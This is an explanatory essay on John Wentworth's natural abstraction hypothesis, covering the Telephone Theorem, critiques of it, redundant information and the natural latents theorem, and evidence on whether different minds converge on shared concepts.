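Wentworth considered it "basically proven" that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures the information that matters far away, although he noted that he had not yet dealt with the summary's size. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the claim was about size, which the theorems do not address. Wentworth agreed that he had claimed too much. He had assumed from his experience of physics that there would be few conserved quantities.

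### Summaries that are useful for a while

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while the abstractions people care about are useful at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. Similarly, hardly anything that people now have words for will have left a trace by the end of the universe.

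The two-bit chain has the same problem. Both bits flip now and then, so in the limit no information about either survives, and an agent following the theorem would keep nothing. Yet anyone ten steps away should clearly keep the signal. Even the gas example works only while the box is sealed. A real box slowly exchanges heat with the room, so its original energy eventually stops being informative.

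Chan, Lang and Jenner are more interested in whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or levels that blend into one another. In the two-bit chain the levels are separate, because the detail's correlation with its copies decays about 255 times as fast as the signal's. Over a wide range of distances the detail has gone and most of the signal remains, so the exact distance hardly affects what to keep. If the signal flipped with probability 0.15 instead of 0.001, there would be no such range. Many everyday objects probably do have such a range, but the Telephone Theorem does not imply that they do.

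Wentworth fully accepted this objection. He said he had been working on finite approximations for a couple of months, and later said they were harder than he had expected. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), he wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and proposed a new one.

### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. A commenter under *What is Abstraction?* asked about a map that contains exactly the right information but in encrypted form, with the key given only as the solution to a practically unsolvable problem. This map is as good as a readable one by Wentworth's formula. Wentworth replied that he had in effect assumed unlimited computing power. He expected a theory of probability for reasoners with limited computing power to give a similar notion of abstraction, under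 which badly scrambled information would not count.

Chan, Lang and Jenner make the same point with one-way permutations, which rearrange the possible values of X and are easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled version of X has the largest possible mutual information with X, yet it is no practical help in recovering it. This matters for the hope that different minds will share abstractions, because two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither can translate. Wentworth agreed, and said he was by then working mainly on how minds represent abstractions.

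Ignoring limits on computation is a serious omission in a theory of embedded agents, since Wentworth began with agents that have limited resources. It also affects his best example, the gas. In classical physics, an isolated gas never loses information, so someone with its exact state and unlimited computing power could run every collision backwards and recover the starting positions. Wentworth needed quantum uncertainty to make the details disappear. But no real agent could measure the molecules precisely enough or do the calculation, so the details would be out of its reach even in classical physics. A theory that included limits on computation might therefore explain why people describe gases by temperature and pressure without relying on noise.

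### Leaks

The programmer Joel Spolsky called an abstraction "leaky" when the details it hides affect the result anyway. His example in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) is TCP, the internet protocol meant to deliver messages reliably over an unreliable network. If the network cable is cut, the message won't arrive.

In the only comment under *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a reader asks how Wentworth's definition deals with a more troubling leak, row hammer. Programmers think of computer memory as a grid of separate ones and zeros, but each bit is physically a small electric charge, and nearby cells interfere with each other. *Stop! Hammer Time*, by Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, describes how attackers exploit this interference to flip bits, which corrupts data and changes how the system behaves. Researchers have bypassed defences that manufacturers said prevented the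 attacks, and the problem is getting worse in newer memory.

A flipped bit can have effects far away, even though the neighbouring cell is part of Z and the distance definition doesn't cover nearby things. For example, the bit might record whether a user has administrator rights, and flipping it would then affect everything the computer controls. In that case the exact charges do matter far away, but this is very rare unless someone causes it deliberately.

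Chan, Lang and Jenner remark that almost all abstractions leak to some extent, and that good ones rarely do. That is reassuring when leaks happen by chance, but a condition on probabilities such as P[Y|X] = P[Y|f(X)] can hold almost exactly in ordinary use of a computer and still fail badly when an attacker looks for exceptions. The strict causal form allows no exceptions, because it must hold for every detailed state that fits the summary, but by that standard the programmer's picture of memory is not a valid abstraction.

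Another option is to add the leak to the map. In a draft paper, Naseredini and Berger ask whether a formal description of how programs run can include row hammer without modelling the physics of the device. Such a description would have to include the possibility that reading or writing one part of memory changes another, with some probability. This map would be somewhat larger than the usual picture of memory but still far smaller than a description of the charges, and a programmer could use it to check whether a defence works.

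## From information at a distance to natural latents

A summary that answers every question about distant things is useful to almost anyone, whatever their goals. In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth had described such summaries as a property of the territory, because the detailed system determines which large classes of queries can be answered with little information. A reader objected that ideas are in the mind, and that different sets of ideas suit different predictions. They were partly talking about different things, since a few numbers can be enough to predict a gas whether or not a given thinker uses them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which grew out of Wentworth's remark, makes one claim about whether such summaries exist and another about whether minds use them.

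### A claim about the world and a claim about minds

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He proposed that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, billions of things could affect a sled's speed, but an experimenter can get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. He also proposed that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. If so, an AI system would probably have concepts such as "tree" and "person", which would make it much easier to align with what people care about.

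The claim about the world could be true even if the claim about minds were false. A spinning gear's rotation speed and temperature are both very small summaries of its atoms, but so is the speed plus twice the temperature, or any other mixture of the two. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the hypothesis therefore needs a further claim, that the summaries minds use are roughly discrete. As of 2023, none of Wentworth's theorems implied this.

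It was also unclear which minds the hypothesis covered. Daniel Filan (2022) asked about this in a podcast interview, *15 – Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question. He argued informally that an agent can influence distant things only through the information that reaches them, so agents with distant goals should care about the same quantities. But he pointed out that an agent could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with only noise in between, so good performance alone can't guarantee shared concepts. He expected the rest of the explanation to come from evolution or training, which he thought would favour strategies that still work when the data change a little.

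Wentworth's favourite evidence was that babies learn a word from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. Babies must therefore already have a short list of things a word could plausibly mean. This is a strong argument that people share such a list, but people also share a type of brain, so it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of mind.

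### The experiments that stalled

Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute the information that matters far away, and check whether it was small and whether people would recognise it. He then planned to train various networks on the same systems and see which summaries they learned. His eventual goal was a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program that could find the abstractions in any environment.

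Wentworth first needed a practical way to do the calculations, because a full table of probabilities would be far too large even for an object as simple as a chair. He had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating each small region as approximately linear. In September 2021, in an update also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall". Chaos depends on how a system moves far from its starting point and comes back close to it, so examining one small region can't show what information chaos will destroy. He went back to theory, and the Telephone Theorem was the main result.

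By March 2023 the theory had still not had a major test, which Chan, Lang and Jenner found worrying. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he used experiments to guide the theory and wasn't yet trying to produce evidence that would persuade others.

### A gear that can be read from any patch

The Telephone Theorem was awkward because the information that survives far from an object can depend on the direction, so the object can need a different summary for each one. Filan illustrated this with a house that has two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other transmitting the heart rates of everyone inside.

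In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth found a way around this by asking how many places contain the same information. In the gear example, one can take any small patch of the metal, average the velocities of its atoms, allow for the distance from the axle, and get a good estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. The rotation speed is redundant because one could lose most of the patches and still estimate it. The exact velocity of a single atom is not redundant, since no distant patch reveals it.

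He turned this into a procedure that discards the state of one patch and draws a new one at random, using the probabilities given all the other patches. This erases the old jitter of the patch's atoms, but the rotation speed survives because the new state has to fit the other patches, which still show it. The step is repeated many times with patches chosen at random, and whatever one can still tell about the original gear is the redundant information. Wentworth argued that once this information is known, parts of the gear that are far enough apart in any direction are independent, so a single summary serves for the whole system.

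In a finite system, however, the procedure eventually destroys almost all information. Take a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing each from the other preserves the result forever. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, 100 redraws leave practically no trace of the original result. More copies slow the loss, but only an infinite number can stop it. Wentworth's argument was therefore about infinitely large systems, and he left the details of the limits for a mathematician to clean up.

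Nate Soares of MIRI thought this was fatal to the result as it stood. He had hoped to learn why "window" is a good concept, and the world contains only finitely many windows. He also constructed an infinite example in which the shared information differed from the value that ever larger finite versions approached, so the theorem might give the wrong answer even for a very large system. In his 2023 review of Wentworth's research, he concluded that the intuitions were good but that Wentworth had oversold the mathematics.

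Soares also criticised a theorem that Wentworth had generalised from classical statistics. Roughly, the theorem shows that if a short summary captures everything a large set of observations reveals about some underlying quantity, then most of the observations follow a simple, standard type of probability distribution. Soares objected that the theorem assumes the short summary exists, when he wanted its existence explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had paid it too little attention. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of a link between this theorem and redundancy was wrong, and that there was an 80 percent chance the link did not hold. Soares still wanted the programme to continue, and thought it plausible that someone could repair the theorem about redundancy.

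### The natural latent theorem

The later theory needs only two observations instead of an infinite number. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe X₁ and X₂. These might be the detailed states of two separate chunks of gas. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may explain the connection between them differently. Each uses a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The only requirement is that each latent accounts for the whole connection, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value:

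P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, but she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. They call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. For the two chunks of gas, the natural latent is roughly the temperature.

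To see why the conditions are sufficient, suppose that Alice's latent is either "hot" or "cold" and that she can read it from either chunk. Suppose also that, for some value of Bob's latent, "hot" and "cold" each had a probability of one half. The chunks are independent given Bob's latent, so X₁ would then indicate "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold" a quarter of the time. But the two readings always agree. Independent readings can always agree only if Bob's latent already determines the result, so Alice's latent is a function of his.

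The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could choose X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ has no uncertainty left once it is known, and so is independent of X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too.

This second half of the proof gives Bob a lot of freedom. If X₁ is the state of every molecule in a chunk of gas, no embedded agent could use it as a latent. Wentworth and Lorell note that the conditions are necessary only if Bob faces no further constraints. If Bob has a small memory, Alice may be able to guarantee translation for some latents that are not natural. The first half of the proof avoids this limitation because it covers every permitted Bob, whatever the size of his memory.

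The guarantee also holds in only one direction, so Bob's latent may contain a lot of detail that Alice's does not. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they carry the same information. A natural latent is the least information needed to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. It is also the most information that can be recovered from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems with limited capacity, and systems that must cope with losing some inputs, will represent natural latents. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved that any particular kind of learner does so.

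### How approximate latents work

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. This is rare, and in practice the interesting cases are approximate. The theorem allows for approximation by measuring the errors in bits.

The two-bit chain from the discussion of distance shows how the conditions trade off. Let X₁ be both bits in one machine and X₂ both bits ten machines later, with the signal in X₁ as the latent. Someone who sees only X₂ has, on average, 0.08 bits of uncertainty about that signal. The detail bits, which the signal does not explain, share only 0.00003 bits of information, so the signal is a good approximate natural latent. If the machines are neighbours, the uncertainty falls to 0.01 bits, but the detail bits share 0.28 bits. Distance therefore removes the unexplained connection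 but slowly makes the latent harder to read. Allowing the conditions to hold approximately also provides the tolerance that the 2020 definition lacked.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent. Unless the coin is close to fair, the same side nearly always has the majority in both batches. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side had the majority in the first.

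According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias can be uncertain about the winner by at most the error in independence plus twice the error in redundancy. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave tightening this bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise. The tighter bound holds because the second batch is related to the first only through the bias, so it can't be a better guide to the winner than the bias itself. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times the actual uncertainty, but still low enough to be useful.

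The winner is not a natural latent, because it doesn't fully explain the connection between the batches. If the first has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, but knowing only that heads won isn't enough to predict that. The bias does fully explain the connection, but an agent can estimate it from 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin only to within about three percentage points. The agent could round the bias, but coarser rounding leaves more of the connection unexplained even as it makes the value easier to read from each batch, so the agent has to compromise.

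### Agreeing on how to divide the world

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on what X₁ and X₂ are. That choice can affect whether a variable is a natural latent. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. But if the agents treat the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂, the bias is approximately a natural latent.

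Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised a more serious version of the problem in 2023, with two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Suppose each is equally likely to be anywhere within a metre of the point on that side. Either particle's position determines the side, and given the side the positions are independent, so the side is an exact natural latent. But a physicist might describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the displacement from one to the other. The centre still determines the side, while the displacement gives no information about it, so the change of variables alone removes the redundancy. The new description has no exact natural latent, because the centre and displacement are still related (particles almost a metre apart must have their centre about half a metre from the point) but no quantity can be determined from each of them separately.

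Wentworth answered that the world itself makes some divisions better than others. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat separate patches of space as the variables, and odd to mix the states of distant patches. How an agent describes the inside of each patch makes no difference, since that doesn't change the information the patch contains. This last point is correct and removes many possible disagreements. But his critics replied that physicists reasonably describe large numbers of particles by a centre of mass and displacements from it, which mixes the states of all the particles. The 2025 theorem does not settle the dispute, because it explains how agents who agree on the parts can come to share a concept that connects them, but not why they would agree on the parts.

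### Do different minds converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default in practice. As part of the evidence, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are approaching a shared representation of the world. In one test, Huh's team gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether a language model and a vision model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement about which items are neighbours. This supports a trend towards agreement, though the models were still far from sharing most of their concepts.

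Other results are also mixed. *Natural Abstractions* reports that image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and that the chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on a set of algebra problems learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order. In animals, neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle occur in flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, but some mammals arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern and others do not.

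Most tests of language models are also limited because the models learn from text that people wrote. A model has to use human concepts to predict that text, whether or not those concepts are natural. A stronger test would use minds that learned from the physical world without human descriptions. AlphaZero comes closer, since it learned chess by playing against itself, but chess is a very small world with rules that people invented.

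People don't always converge on the same abstractions. A reader of the 2021 post gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators found it extremely hard to see what a bird's-eye chart represented. Both groups had human brains and sailed the same kind of sea, but they had different tools.

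Wentworth's version of the hypothesis can accommodate this to some extent. He does not expect every mind to use every natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would pick it up quickly from a few examples. The hypothesis does rule out a large number of slightly different concepts of snow, with no way to tell which one a speaker means. Soares expected something closer to that. He thought a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it notices. The evidence so far doesn't decide between the two views, because it mostly measures how similar two minds are overall, while Wentworth and Soares disagree about how many other concepts would have worked equally well.

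### What remains unsolved

In *The Plan – 2025 Update*, Wentworth writes that he still considers abstraction the most robust bottleneck for AI alignment research, meaning the problem that blocks the widest range of otherwise workable plans. As in 2019, he counts the effort to clear up confusions about embedded agency among those plans. Natural latents were his main project in 2023 and 2024. He describes them as a "major foothold" and says one could reasonably call them the only rigorous one so far. By 2025 he was looking for the next one and did not yet know what it would look like.

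Natural latents have helped somewhat with the question of discreteness. In an electronic circuit, a wire's voltage can be measured at many points along that wire but not elsewhere, which distinguishes it from the voltages of other wires. The same method would not separate a gear's speed from its temperature, since both can be measured from any patch of the gear.

A larger gap is that the theory describes which information an agent should keep but gives little detail about how to represent it, so the earlier objection about scrambled information still applies. Wentworth calls this side of the work wide open. He hopes to learn about it by training different networks on data from real physical systems and looking for regularities in how they store what they learn.

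The theory also lacks a general account of high-level laws. For a gas, it can identify energy, volume and the number of particles as the quantities worth keeping, but it does not provide the equation that relates them to pressure. It also has no general method for generating a realistic example of the details in one small region from a summary. An agent that plans with a map needs the laws to predict what its actions will do, and sometimes needs the details to carry them out.
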